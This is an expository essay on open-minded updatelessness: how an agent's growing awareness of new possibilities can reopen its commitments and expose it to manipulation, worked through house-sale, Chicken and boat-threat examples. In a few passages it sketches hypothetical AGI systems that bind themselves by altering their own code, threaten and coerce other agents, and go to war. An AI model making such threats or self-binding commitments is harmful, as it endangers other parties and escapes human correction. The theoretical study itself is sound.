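# Manipulating what a committed agent is aware of

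## Commitments, unawareness and why a new possibility can change a policy

A negotiator can sometimes change another party's firm position without improving the offer or proving anything, just by mentioning a possibility the other party had not thought of. Suppose a woman selling her house has resolved to refuse anything under $400,000. A buyer offers $385,000 for the house as is, with no inspection, and she turns him down. He then asks what she will do if the next buyer's inspector finds an old oil tank under the lawn. He doesn't claim there is one, but she has only ever lived with gas heating and had never considered that people bury oil tanks in gardens. She can now imagine a sale collapsing over one, so she accepts the $385,000.

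An agent commits to a plan based on the possibilities it can think of at the time. When it later thinks of another, it has a reason to reconsider the plan, and whoever prompted the thought may profit. Philosophers, economists and decision theorists (who study how an agent should choose) have each worked on parts of this problem. The most direct treatment is *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), in which Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what a committed agent should do on discovering a possibility that would have changed the commitment. They had future AI systems in mind, but most of their argument applies to any agent that makes plans.

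### Policies and priors

A policy is a plan for what an agent will do in each situation it might face. The seller's policy was to accept at $400,000 or above and refuse below. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with, before it learns which possibility holds. In the usual picture of rational choice, the agent revises those probabilities as it learns more and then does whatever looks best by the revised ones. An updateless agent instead follows the policy that looks best from its prior, even after it has learned more.

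A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows where the two part company. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the player for $100 and gives nothing back. On tails it pays the player $1,000, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a plain loss of $100. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

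0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450,

and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. A player who could bind herself in advance would do so. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, set the prize at $10,000, which makes the expected gain $4,950, and closed off the easy way out: the player hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so she has no chance to sign a contract beforehand. An updateless player pays anyway, because paying is part of the policy that was best before the toss.

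Later the same year, Wei Dai proposed a general decision procedure in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* lists that post as the first description of what became known as updateless decision theory. Updatelessness is a broader way of planning that several decision theories can share.

An updateless agent can act on what it observes, though the word "updateless" suggests an agent that refuses to learn. For example, its policy can be to press the red button when a red light comes on and the blue button when a blue one does. After seeing the light, it does not reconsider which policy was the right one to have.

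That stubbornness is useful against anyone who can predict it. If the other side knows that a party will give way in response to the facts, it can arrange the facts to make that happen. But a stubborn party relies entirely on its prior, which covers only the possibilities it had thought of when it set that prior.

### Uncertainty and unawareness

The seller was uncertain about many things, such as whether the roof would last another ten years. She might have put the chance at four in five. But she was unaware of the oil tank, meaning that she had never conceived of the possibility, so she had not even judged it unlikely. Macé and colleagues give the example of a board game player who has never heard of a crucial rule and discovers it halfway through the game. Awareness growth is coming to conceive of a possibility for the first time.

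Awareness can grow in two ways, and *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) illustrates both with a trip to the cinema. Someone expects tonight's film to be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. If it occurs to her that the film might be a drama, she has to add a genre to her list, which is called expansion. If it occurs to her that the language might be easy or difficult to follow, each possibility on her list splits into finer ones, which is called refinement.

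The boundary of unawareness is less sharp than the definition suggests. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) describes a guest in a friend's flat who hears singing from the shower and wonders whether it is the friend, Bob, or Bob's landlord. The singer then shouts something that reveals he is a second tenant. A guest on a first visit to what looks like communal housing will be mildly surprised, while an old friend of the household who has stayed there many times will be astonished. Neither had thought of a second tenant, yet their reactions differ, so Mahtani concludes that each must already have had some attitude toward the idea, and perhaps even a probability, without being conscious of it. If that is right, people bring existing attitudes to new possibilities and will find some suggestions absurd as soon as they hear them.

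Still, conditionalization, the standard rule for changing one's mind, does not cover the case. Under this rule, an agent who learns that A is true should set its new probability for B to its old probability for A and B together, divided by its old probability for A. *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew 2022) gives an example. Suppose you give probabilities of 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12 to your friend Jan's being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. If you learn that Jan is not a conservative, you divide the other two probabilities by their sum, 5/12, and get 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist. But if you learn nothing about Jan and instead acquire the concept of a leftist, you have no old probability for "Jan is a leftist" to put into the formula.

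Forcing the new possibility into the old prior makes matters worse. Say an agent has thought of X and Y only, and is certain that one of them holds, so that P(X or Y) = 1. Then Z, which is incompatible with both, occurs to it. For any evidence E to which the agent gave a positive probability,

P(X or Y | E) = P((X or Y) and E) / P(E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1.

If the agent only conditionalizes its old prior, it stays certain of "X or Y" whatever it learns, and it always gives Z probability zero. No amount of evidence could convince a seller who reasoned this way that there is an oil tank. So when Macé and colleagues write of an agent "revising" its prior, they mean that it sets a new prior over the enlarged list of possibilities, not that it conditionalizes the old one.

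### How much weight the newcomer gets

The best-known proposal for that operation is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced. Under this rule, awareness growth leaves the ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities unchanged. In Mahtani's example, someone assigns probability 0.4 to cold rain and 0.1 to cold snow, and then realizes that it might be misty. Rain must stay four times as likely as snow. If mist gets probability 0.2, rain drops to 0.32 and snow to 0.08. If mist gets 0.9, they drop to 0.04 and 0.01. Both results satisfy the rule, because it doesn't directly constrain the probability of the new possibility.

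A committed agent's decision depends on that weight. Suppose the seller expects $400,000 from the next buyer if there is no tank and $340,000 if there is one. If the probability of a tank is p, holding out is worth $400,000 − $60,000p, so the current $385,000 offer is better once p exceeds 1/4. She can keep all her old ratios whether p is above or below 1/4.

Even the part of the rule that does constrain her is doubtful. Both Mahtani and Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can bear on how the old ones compare, in which case their ratio should change. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a remark is enough to change it. You see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you become convinced they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning your surprise party. You had not thought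 of that, and now an affair seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship than it did before.

Mahtani's own counterexample is a pair of cases with the same starting probabilities. In the flat, the guest assigns 1/2 to the landlord and 1/2 to Bob. When the guest thinks of a second tenant, it seems right to take some probability from both. In the other case, a fair coin is about to land heads (1/2) or tails (1/2), and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads should stay at 1/2, so all the probability you assign to Stonehenge must come from the lion. No formula that uses only the starting probabilities can give both answers.

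The rule has defenders. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, takes Mahtani's cases to show that an account of belief change needs an earlier step, in which the agent works out how its set of possibilities has changed before it assigns probabilities to the new set. Schipper (2025) loosens the rule instead. His agent holds several candidate priors, acts on the one it trusts most, and applies reverse Bayesianism to all of them when it becomes aware of a new possibility. If the agent was even slightly unsure of its favorite prior, the new possibility can lead it to switch to another, and the agent then no longer looks reverse Bayesian to an outside observer.

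Pettigrew's result is the most troubling one for anyone dealing with a clever counterpart. He took six arguments for conditionalization and applied each to awareness growth. The arguments all agree on how to respond to new evidence, but they support three different norms for awareness growth, of which one allows any response and another is implausibly strict. He concludes that rationality constrains the response to a new possibility much less than the response to new evidence. A seller who hears evidence of a tank can at least ask how far it ought to move her, but there is no agreed answer to how she should respond to the mere suggestion of one.

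One way to prepare is to reserve some probability for a catch-all, the hypothesis that the truth is something the agent has not thought of. The philosopher of science John Earman described it as a well from which probability is drawn for new theories as they arrive, leaving the probabilities of the old ones unchanged. If the seller had reserved 5 percent for "some problem I haven't imagined", the tank could get at most 5 percent, far short of the 25 that would change her mind. But it is unclear what would justify the figure of 5 percent, and Earman himself was dissatisfied because less is left for each later theory. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) likewise splits the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a fresh catch-all. It builds on a suggestion by the philosopher Abner Shimony, who would have put no number on the catch-all. Without a number, there is no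 limit on how much probability a new hypothesis can get. With or without one, the agent cannot plan for the catch-all in any detail, since its only content is that everything on the list is wrong.

### Keeping the plan or reopening it

Statisticians had a similar disagreement long before anyone wrote about updatelessness. In a discussion reproduced in *G.A. Barnard: The "catch-all" factor* (2015), Dennis Lindley said that his probabilities held only among the hypotheses suggested so far. If somebody proposed a brilliant new one tomorrow, he said, "well of course we bring it in". M. S. Bartlett objected that this would be inconsistent.

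Macé and colleagues call an updateless agent closed-minded if it keeps its policy when its awareness grows. Such an agent puts consistency first. A closed-minded seller would have refused the $385,000 whether or not there was a tank. This makes her impossible to talk round, but it also commits her to a plan that she can now see was made in ignorance. Sometimes the plan also gives no instruction, as when the newly discovered rule of the board game forbids the planned move.

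An open-minded agent (the term is from Wenmackers and Romeijn) is an updateless agent that re-evaluates its policy when its awareness grows. It first works out the prior it now thinks it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of. It then asks which policy is best under that reconstructed prior.

This still differs greatly from changing one's mind in the ordinary way, as the coin game shows. Suppose the coin has landed heads, the predictor is asking for $100, and it only now occurs to the player that some predictors might take the money on heads and never pay anyone on tails. Let q be the probability she now thinks she should have given, at the start, to facing such a predictor. Judged from before the toss, paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × (1 − q) × $1,000, or $450 − $500q, so she keeps paying unless q is above 0.9. Her calculation includes the new possibility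 but not the fact that the coin landed heads, which would lead an ordinary reasoner to refuse.

The weak point is the phrase "should have had". Pettigrew imagines someone who assigns a probability of one third each to Jan's being liberal, centrist and conservative. She then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, and moves to a quarter for each of the four positions, reasoning that she would have done so had she known of all four from the start. This reconstructed prior is not unreasonable, but it raises the total for "liberal" from a third to a half. A counterpart could raise it further just by naming more varieties of liberal.

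Macé and colleagues recognize that open-mindedness exposes an agent to manipulation. They define two versions of open-mindedness, ex-ante optimal (EA-OMU) and unexploitable (UE-OMU), which differ on whether the agent should revise its commitments when doing so would reward an adversary.

### Committing before thinking

An agent with unlimited time could avoid much of the trouble by thinking of everything before committing. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives a reason to expect agents to commit first instead. In a commitment race, each side gains by committing before the other, and so commits before thinking enough. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver now has to swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels without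 knowing that the other has done so, they crash.

Kokotajlo describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences as bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and as cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. Among such agents, whoever commits first largely dictates what the others do. Committing first here means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, even if the other agent committed earlier in time. An agent that is still uncommitted when it learns of the other's commitment will adapt to it.

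This creates pressure toward ignorance. More thinking would improve the commitment, and both sides would be better off if both thought longer, but each gains by cutting its own thinking short. Thinking about the other side is also risky, because an agent may discover a commitment that it then feels obliged to accommodate. Thinking is also how agents discover possibilities they had missed. Going updateless is an extreme form of committing early, since it amounts to making a great many commitments at once.

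Kokotajlo worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a human, which might bind itself simply by altering its own code. He imagines two such systems that each resolve, after some brief game-theoretic reasoning, to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are respectable formulas for dividing a surplus, but they sometimes give different results. Years later the systems meet and go to war. Macé and colleagues describe this as a failure of awareness, because a young AGI may never have conceived of its counterparts' attitudes to fairness, and a race gives it a reason to become updateless before it does.

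It is hard to judge how likely any of this is. Kokotajlo labeled his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", though he later added that they had stood the test of time. The argument in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) relied on each side declining to simulate the other until it had committed, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. Open-mindedness softens the consequences of a hasty commitment but does not remove the incentive to make one. Kokotajlo also offers his own experience as a small piece of evidence. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself to anything.

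### What a counterpart can do

The buyer of the house can manipulate the seller in three ways. He can raise a real possibility to lower the price, as when he mentions a buried tank because he knows that old houses in the area do have them. He can invent a possibility, either by making up the tank or by naming a danger he knows this house cannot have. Or he can withhold a possibility. For example, he may have heard that the city is considering a railway station two streets away, which the seller has never thought of.

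Raising or inventing a possibility works only if the seller is willing to reopen her policy. A closed-minded seller is safe from the buyer's inventions, but she also ignores true warnings. An open-minded seller has to decide how much weight to give the tank, and when the buyer mentions it, she may not be able to tell a real tank from an invented one. Withholding a possibility works on both sellers. Neither seller's awareness grows, so neither has a reason to reconsider, and both will sell the house for $400,000 to a buyer who would have paid much more.

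## Chicken: making the other player think of a reckless opponent

Macé and colleagues build their argument around a player who raises a possibility just by driving straight on, rather than by mentioning it, as the buyer of the house did.

The example is a version of Chicken between Alice and a predictor who knows exactly how she will act. The predictor moves first and either swerves or dares, which means driving on. Alice sees his move before making hers. Her utility, which measures how good an outcome is for her, is 0 if she wins by daring when he swerves, −1 if she swerves after he dares, and −10 if both dare and crash.

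Two letters describe Alice's policy. The first gives her action if the predictor swerves and the second gives her action if he dares, so *ds* means "dare if he swerves, swerve if he dares". The predictor knows the policy and picks his best response to it.

| Alice's policy | Predictor's move | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| dd | swerves | 0 |
| ds | dares | −1 |
| sd | swerves | below 0 |
| ss | dares | −1 |

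Only the second letter matters to him. If Alice would dare in the face of a dare, he swerves, and otherwise he dares.

The best policy, *dd*, has Alice dare even if the predictor has dared, although she would then get −10 instead of the −1 she would get by swerving. Because the predictor knows that she would dare anyway, he swerves. If her policy were instead to respond to his move as best she could, he would know that too and dare, and she would end up with −1. Macé and colleagues compare this to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if he foresaw that the player would leave a smaller prize on the table. Although the predictor in Chicken moves first, Alice is in effect the driver who has thrown out her steering wheel, because he adapts to her policy.

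In symbols, the expected utility of a policy σ is

U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, u(o) is Alice's utility for an outcome, and p(σ → o) is its probability supposing that she follows σ. Decision theorists disagree about how to read "supposing". Evidential decision theory uses an ordinary conditional probability, while functional decision theory works out what would happen if Alice's decision procedure had σ as its output. The disagreement makes no difference here, because Alice is certain how the predictor responds to each policy.

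### An opponent who dares regardless

Suppose now that some predictors dare whatever Alice's policy is. Macé and colleagues call such an opponent the crazy type, and one who adapts to her policy the normal type. The crazy type includes anyone who dares by mistake or because he wrongly expects Alice to swerve. It also includes someone perfectly rational who would rather crash than give way. Dagon, a commenter on their post, added that a normal opponent who had committed first would look just the same. Macé and colleagues concede that a crazy driver may be quite unlikely in Chicken. They are more concerned with bargaining, where the other side may have bound itself to an idea of fairness that the agent has never considered.

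Alice knows that both types exist but cannot tell which one she is facing. She gives the crazy type a prior probability of p. If she follows *dd*, the normal type swerves and the crazy type crashes into her, so

U(dd) = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p.

If she follows *ds*, both types dare, the crazy one because he always does and the normal one because he knows it will work. She swerves and gets −1 either way:

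U(ds) = −1.

Swerving is therefore better once p exceeds 1/10, which is the loss from giving way divided by the loss from a crash. If the loss from a crash were 1,000 instead of 10, a chance of just over one in a thousand would be enough to make her swerve.

When p is below the threshold, say 1/20, *dd* is worth −0.5, and an updateless Alice sticks to it even if she sees the opponent dare. She can then infer that he is crazy, since a normal opponent would have swerved, but she drives into him anyway. An agent who updated would swerve after seeing a dare, but every normal predictor would know this and dare, so that agent would lose 1 in every game.

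### A dare that changes the game

So far Alice has known which types of opponent exist. Now suppose she has never thought of the crazy type. She believes that every predictor adapts to her policy, so she is certain that her opponent will swerve if she always dares. When he dares anyway, no type she knows of can explain it, and Macé and colleagues assume that this makes her think of the crazy type.

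They describe the situation with a framework from Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2009), in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, which represents a game by several trees instead of one. The largest tree contains every way the game can really go, and smaller trees show the game as a less aware player sees it. Alice starts out with a tree that contains only the normal type. When she sees a dare, she moves to the larger tree. A history of the game now has to record what she is aware of as well as what she has seen, which gives three histories:

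- **h1:** she has seen a swerve and is aware only of the normal type.
- **h2:** she has seen a dare and is aware only of the normal type.
- **h3:** she has seen a dare and is aware of both types.

Alice can imagine h2 in advance and has a plan for it, but she never gets there because any real dare takes her to h3.

Alice's policy now needs three letters, one for each history. Under *ddd* she dares at all three, and under *dds* she dares at h1 and h2 but swerves at h3. She cannot have chosen the third letter at the start, because she could not conceive of h3. Heifetz and colleagues say that a player in such a game does not necessarily "own" her full strategy at the beginning. The predictor, however, is fully aware throughout and can foresee the third letter even before Alice can conceive of h3.

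If he foresees *ddd*, he swerves, and Alice wins without thinking of the crazy type. If he foresees *dds*, he dares even though he is not crazy, because he knows that daring will make her think of the crazy type and that she will then swerve. If she did not think of the crazy type, she would drive on and they would crash.

Alice's third letter depends on the value of p she settles on at h3. Since she is updateless, this is the probability she should have given a crazy opponent before the game, not after the dare. Suppose she follows the principle of indifference, which Macé and colleagues offer as an illustration but call unrealistic. It gives each possibility on a list the same probability, so p = 1/2. Daring is then worth −10 × 1/2 = −5 and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves.

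| Policy | Against the normal type | Against the crazy type | Expected utility at p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ddd | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| dds | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the predictor is normal, thinking of the crazy type has lowered Alice's payoff by 1. The trick would not have worked if she had considered crazy opponents beforehand and given them a probability of 1/20. She would have dared in reply, and he would have known this and swerved. The trick also fails if she discovers the crazy type during the game but concludes that she should have given it 1/20, because her best policy is then *ddd*, the same as if she were closed-minded. It works only if the possibility is new to her and she takes it seriously enough to raise p above 1/10.

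Being suspicious doesn't protect Alice, even if she reasons correctly. Heifetz and colleagues argue that when an opponent makes a player aware of something, she should work out why he did it rather than treat it as an accident. If Alice does this, she sees that a normal predictor would dare in order to make her swerve. But a crazy one would dare too, so if she is going to swerve, she learns nothing from the dare about which type he is. If she is going to hold firm, only a crazy opponent would dare, so she learns that he is crazy and that she will lose 10 by holding firm.

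The predictor also needs Alice to think of the right explanation, and a surprise does not determine which one she will think of. Heifetz and colleagues give the example of a decision maker who thinks the world can be in only one state. An expert gives her advice that makes no sense in that state, even though lying would badly hurt the expert. She might then conceive of a second state in which the advice is good for both of them, and follow it. Or she might conceive of one in which the expert honestly recommends something that benefits the expert and harms her, and ignore the advice. Either state would explain the advice. Alice could likewise decide, as Macé and colleagues mention, that her eyes had deceived her and the predictor had really swerved. She would then drive straight into a normal predictor who had only meant to frighten her. In the model, the predictor avoids this because he can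 foresee her thoughts. An ordinary player would have to guess what she would think, or give her the explanation along with the surprise.

The discovery also doesn't protect Alice the next time she plays. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, distinguishes learning, in which a player discards possibilities, from discovery, in which she adds them. In his simplest example, a manager delegates a job because she knows of only two of the three things the worker could do with it. The worker does the third and leaves her with nothing, so next time she does the job herself. But if Alice plays against a normal predictor again, she is aware of the crazy type from the start, still gives it probability 1/2, and still swerves.

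### Two properties that conflict

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if its way of choosing policies allows a case, with some prior and some type of adversary, in which both of these conditions hold:

1. The adversary's best policy increases the agent's awareness.
2. Against that adversary, the policies that the agent now considers best have strictly lower expected utility than the policies that were best before its awareness grew. The agent calculates both figures from its new state of awareness.

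When p is 1/2, open-minded Alice meets both conditions. The normal predictor's best policy is to dare, which makes her aware of the crazy type. Against the normal predictor, she gets −1 from *dds* but would have got 0 from *ddd*.

The second condition covers only games against that adversary. By revising, Alice loses 1 if the opponent is normal and saves 9 if he is crazy, so by her own estimate she gains 4 on average, but she still counts as exploitable. A fully aware Alice with the same prior would also swerve and lose 1 to every normal predictor, but she would not count as exploitable in this sense, because nobody had raised her awareness.

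The two open-minded rules respond to this in opposite ways. Under EA-OMU, whenever an agent's awareness grows, it starts following the available policy that is ex-ante optimal, meaning best when judged beforehand using its reconstructed prior. A policy is available if it matches everything the agent has done so far. If Alice really had thrown out her steering wheel, for example, *dds* would no longer be available.

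Under UE-OMU, an agent does the same unless revising its policy would make it exploitable. In that case, it accepts only the policies that were acceptable before its awareness grew. Alice would keep *ddd*, as a closed-minded agent would. The two kinds of agent differ when no adversary stands to gain. For example, if a board game player discovers a rule that her opponent would have preferred her to miss, UE-OMU lets her change her plan, while a closed-minded player keeps the old one.

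No rule can be both ex-ante optimal and unexploitable in every case, as Chicken with p above 1/10 shows. Leaving randomized responses aside, Alice has two policies at h3, *dds* and *ddd*. Ex-ante optimality requires *dds*, since −1 is better than −10p. Unexploitability requires *ddd*, because under *dds* the normal predictor dares and she gets −1 against him instead of 0.

The problem arises because Alice has to treat both types alike. If she could recognize a normal predictor, she would dare against him and swerve only for the crazy type. Her expected utility would be −p, or −0.5 at p = 1/2, and no normal predictor could profit from frightening her. Macé and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which an adversary can make the agent aware of something that changes its mind in the adversary's favor. Changing its mind hurts the agent in the worlds where the adversary does this, but it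 is the best policy across all worlds together.

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) sees a fundamental trade-off between responding to what one learns and resisting manipulation. He thinks open-minded updatelessness does not remove the trade-off and only helps an agent choose which partial commitments are worth making, though he notes that others still dispute this.

UE-OMU looks worse when we consider which predictors Alice faces at h3. A normal predictor swerves for a UE-OMU Alice, so he never makes her aware of the crazy type. Only a crazy predictor does, so whenever she learns that crazy opponents exist, she is already facing one, and her rule makes her crash into him.

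### When Alice's estimate is wrong

All of these figures use Alice's own p. Dagon objected that the model leaves out the actual mix of opponents. Suppose a share q of predictors really are crazy. Alice then loses an average of 10q per game if she keeps the old policy and 1 if she swerves, so keeping the old policy is better only if q is below 1/10.

If q is 1/100 and she has settled on p = 1/2, she loses 1 per game, when she would have lost only 0.1 by holding firm. In Dagon's words, she has "LOST VALUE" by giving too much weight to the crazy opponent. If q is 3/10, the same change of policy saves her 2 per game, because she would have lost 3 by holding firm.

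If Alice revises when she should have held firm, she loses 1 − 10q per game, which is never more than 1. If she holds firm when she should have revised, she loses 10q − 1, which can be as much as 9. So if she has no idea of the true share, she has good reason to swerve. This depends on how bad the crash is. If she lost only 2 in a crash, the threshold would be 1/2 and she could lose no more than 1 per game from either mistake.

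The reply was that it is unclear what "too much" weight means, since Alice is acting on the prior she now thinks she should have had. That answers the charge that she is irrational, but it doesn't help her much if the prior is badly wrong. A normal predictor benefits exactly when she overestimates how many predictors are crazy.

Dagon had two other objections. One relied on conservation of expected evidence, the principle that an agent cannot expect its probability for a hypothesis to rise on average. If Alice expected the game to make crazy opponents seem more likely, she should have thought them more likely already. But as Macé and colleagues pointed out, Alice has no concept of a crazy opponent before the dare, so she cannot expect to become more confident that she is facing one.

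The other was that Alice could allow for her own ignorance in advance. The paper took this to mean reserving some probability for a catch-all, and agreed that she should. Doing so might even stop her from committing to dare. But once the crazy type occurs to her, she still has to choose between the plan she made without considering it and the plan she would have made if she had considered it.

### Why Macé, Clifton and Kollin accept the loss

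The paper favors EA-OMU even though it is sometimes exploitable. It compares Alice with a version of herself who knew about crazy opponents all along. If *p* is 1/2, that version would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of her too. EA-OMU leads the Alice who learns about crazy opponents later to the same policy. If she kept *ddd*, she would be judging her plan by the prior she held when she knew less.

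They describe this as a form of deference. When an agent commits, it recognizes it hasn't thought of everything, so it defers to a later self who will have thought of more. They think UE-OMU "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation". When p = 1/2, Alice would have to accept an expected utility of −5 instead of −1 to avoid losing 1 to a normal predictor, which supports their view.

The preference is also related to the pressure against thinking in commitment races. An EA-OMU agent aims to follow the policy that is best according to its more aware prior, so it can keep thinking of new possibilities after committing. According to the paper, other agents then have an incentive to make it aware only of things it would have wanted to know about at the outset.

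That last claim is true by Alice's estimate, but her estimate can be wrong. If p is 1/2 and q is 1/100, the predictor has told her nothing false, since crazy opponents do exist, but she would be better off by 0.9 per game if she had never thought of them. In the discussion, Kokotajlo asked why this was any less objectionable than ordinary exploitation by threats.

### Whether to stop being open-minded

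Macé and colleagues think an agent that follows EA-OMU would want to stop following it and become closed-minded only if at least one of three things is true. Open-mindedness might take more computation. The agent might believe staying open-minded could lead it to beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse. Or the environment might treat the two kinds of agent differently, for instance because other agents find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment.

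The third reason cannot arise with the perfect predictor in their game, who can predict an open-minded Alice as easily as a closed-minded one. But it could easily arise with a human driver, who might swerve only for someone known never to reconsider. An agent dealing with a clever counterpart would naturally worry about the second reason, since the counterpart may choose which new ideas the agent encounters.

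A comment on Soto's post suggests how an agent can decide whether to stay open-minded. If the agent knows of specific reasons why open-mindedness could hurt it, such as other agents who would punish it, then its own open-minded reasoning can lead it to stop. Otherwise, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness does more harm than good, so the agent may as well stay open-minded.

Alice is an awkward case for this advice. Before the dare, she thinks she will win every game whether or not she is open-minded, so she has no specific reason to close her mind. After the dare, with p at 1/2, she thinks swerving is the better policy and is glad to be open-minded. She sees no reason to change at either point, even if almost all of her opponents are normal and she is losing to every normal one.

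Macé and colleagues left a fuller treatment for later because it would require modeling what an agent believes about its own future beliefs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) also addresses the general question of when an agent keeps its way of making decisions, and sketches some basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

### Where p comes from

Alice's choice depends on whether p is above or below 1/10, and the model does not determine p. The paper treats the method for setting priors as an input. It also leaves open how an open-minded agent should handle mathematical facts it has not worked out, and whether the agent should be open-minded about its own values.

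Reverse Bayesianism does not help Alice. She started with only one type of opponent in mind, so there is no ratio between old possibilities for the rule to preserve.

Under indifference, p depends on how she divides up the possibilities. With two types on her list, p is 1/2. If she distinguishes opponents who dare by mistake from those who dare because they like crashing, there are three types and p is 2/3. For p to be 1/10, she would have to think of nine kinds of normal predictor for one kind of crazy one.

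Macé and colleagues suggest that Alice could more realistically consider where her opponents come from, for example by asking what evolution would have produced. They point to the model in Abreu and Sethi's *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining* (2003), in which behaving in a more sophisticated way lowers rational players' payoffs. However small this reduction is, a population can be evolutionarily stable only if it also contains some "behavioral" players, who are not fully rational. Stability also restricts which kinds of behavioral player can coexist and in what proportions. If Alice's opponents came from such a population, she would be wrong to assume they were all rational. But she would have to know that they came from one, and she could not learn the share of crazy drivers in a game of Chicken from a result about bargaining.

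The authors would like an agent to have principles for assigning a prior to any set of possibilities, and they allow those principles to change as the agent reflects. They admit that good principles may not exist. Letting the principles change also gives a counterpart another way to manipulate Alice. He could persuade her that indifference is the right way to weigh the types of opponent she already considers, instead of naming a new type.

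An updateless agent does not lower p as evidence comes in, which raises the question of how long p should last. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) illustrates the problem with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the predictor comes back every week, forever, and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. An agent that follows standard updateless decision theory pays every time. Demski considers a weaker requirement, under which an agent may act on an outdated prior as long as that prior eventually takes in everything the agent has observed, but he does not insist on it as a rule of rationality. It would do little for Alice, because normal and crazy opponents both dare against a player who swerves, so she could not tell which type she was facing even after a hundred games.

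*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns some of the ideas in *Open-minded updatelessness* into an explicit model, in which the hypotheses in an agent's prior bargain over its policy. Each hypothesis has a guaranteed minimum, which is the expected utility the agent would get under that hypothesis if it updated in the ordinary way. The agent picks the policy that maximizes the product of the gains above those minimums. In Chicken, an Alice who updates will swerve after a dare, so her minimum is −1 whether the opponent is normal or crazy. Switching to *ddd* would gain her 1 if he is normal but lose her 9 if he is crazy, which breaks the guarantee. If this game is all there is to bargain over, she has to swerve even if p is one in a million. Her decision would no longer depend on getting p right, but a normal predictor could more easily make her swerve, because he would only have to make her think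 of the crazy type, however unlikely she found it.

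## Threats made so that the other side will take them into account

Commenting on the post by Macé and colleagues, Kokotajlo asked what would happen if everyone knew that surprising an open-minded agent could change its policy. He imagined updateless agents, each following the policy that looks best from its reconstructed prior. Those priors keep changing as the agents think of new possibilities, including strange strategies that other agents might use.

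An agent can put a strategy into the other agents' priors just by adopting it. Suppose the strategy is to punish anyone who refuses a demand. If the others give that strategy enough weight, each will conclude that it should have planned to comply from the start. An agent that foresees this has a reason to adopt such a strategy before the others adopt theirs. Kokotajlo wrote that this is "literally the commitment races problem".

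Macé has elsewhere described a game against a perfect predictor as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits and a follower chooses the best response. In Chicken, Alice is the leader until an opponent surprises her, and then she becomes the follower.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, agents hurry to commit so that others will learn of the commitment and adjust. They have much less reason to hurry if the others are updateless, because an updateless agent doesn't adjust its policy to what it learns. Open-mindedness restores some of that reason, because an open-minded agent will adjust to a commitment if it had never thought of anything like it. The race is then to make commitments that nobody else has thought of. It also favors closed-minded agents. If the agent making a threat were open-minded, its target could talk it out of the threat by making a surprising commitment of its own.

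### A threat against a boat

Kokotajlo described the threat in a few lines, without numbers. Suppose a stranger threatens to sink Alice's boat, worth $100,000, unless she pays him $20,000. It has never occurred to her that anyone would do this.

1. The stranger knows that Alice follows EA-OMU. He binds himself to sink the boat if she refuses, and tells her so.
2. Alice does not treat the threat as evidence about what kind of person he is, because she is updateless. But she can now conceive of people who sink boats, so she works out the prior she should have had with such people in it.
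3. She sees that two kinds of people would threaten someone known to pay. Opportunists do it only because they foresee the payment. Fanatics threaten everyone and always carry out the threat.
4. If she pays, she loses $20,000 to either kind. If she refuses, opportunists leave her alone and fanatics cost her $100,000. Paying is therefore the better policy if fanatics make up more than a fifth of the people who would threaten a payer.
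5. She decides that they do, and pays. The stranger is an opportunist who expected this, which is why he bound himself in the first place.

A closed-minded Alice would have refused, and the stranger would have foreseen that and left her alone. The threshold of 1/5 is her loss from giving in divided by her loss if the threat is carried out, a ratio like the 1/10 threshold in Chicken.

Alice reasons correctly at every step, given the weight she assigns to fanatics, but she assigned them none until an opportunist made her think of them. In Kokotajlo's version, the threatener gloats that although Alice won't update, her awareness will grow, "and so then you'll cave".

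### What a familiar threat cannot do

Kokotajlo granted that a reconstructed prior might be harder to influence than a posterior, the probabilities an agent holds after taking its evidence into account. If Alice has always given crazy drivers a probability of 1/20 and then sees a dare, her posterior jumps to 1, but her prior stays at 1/20 and she sticks to her plan. An opponent can change her prior only by doing something it did not already include.

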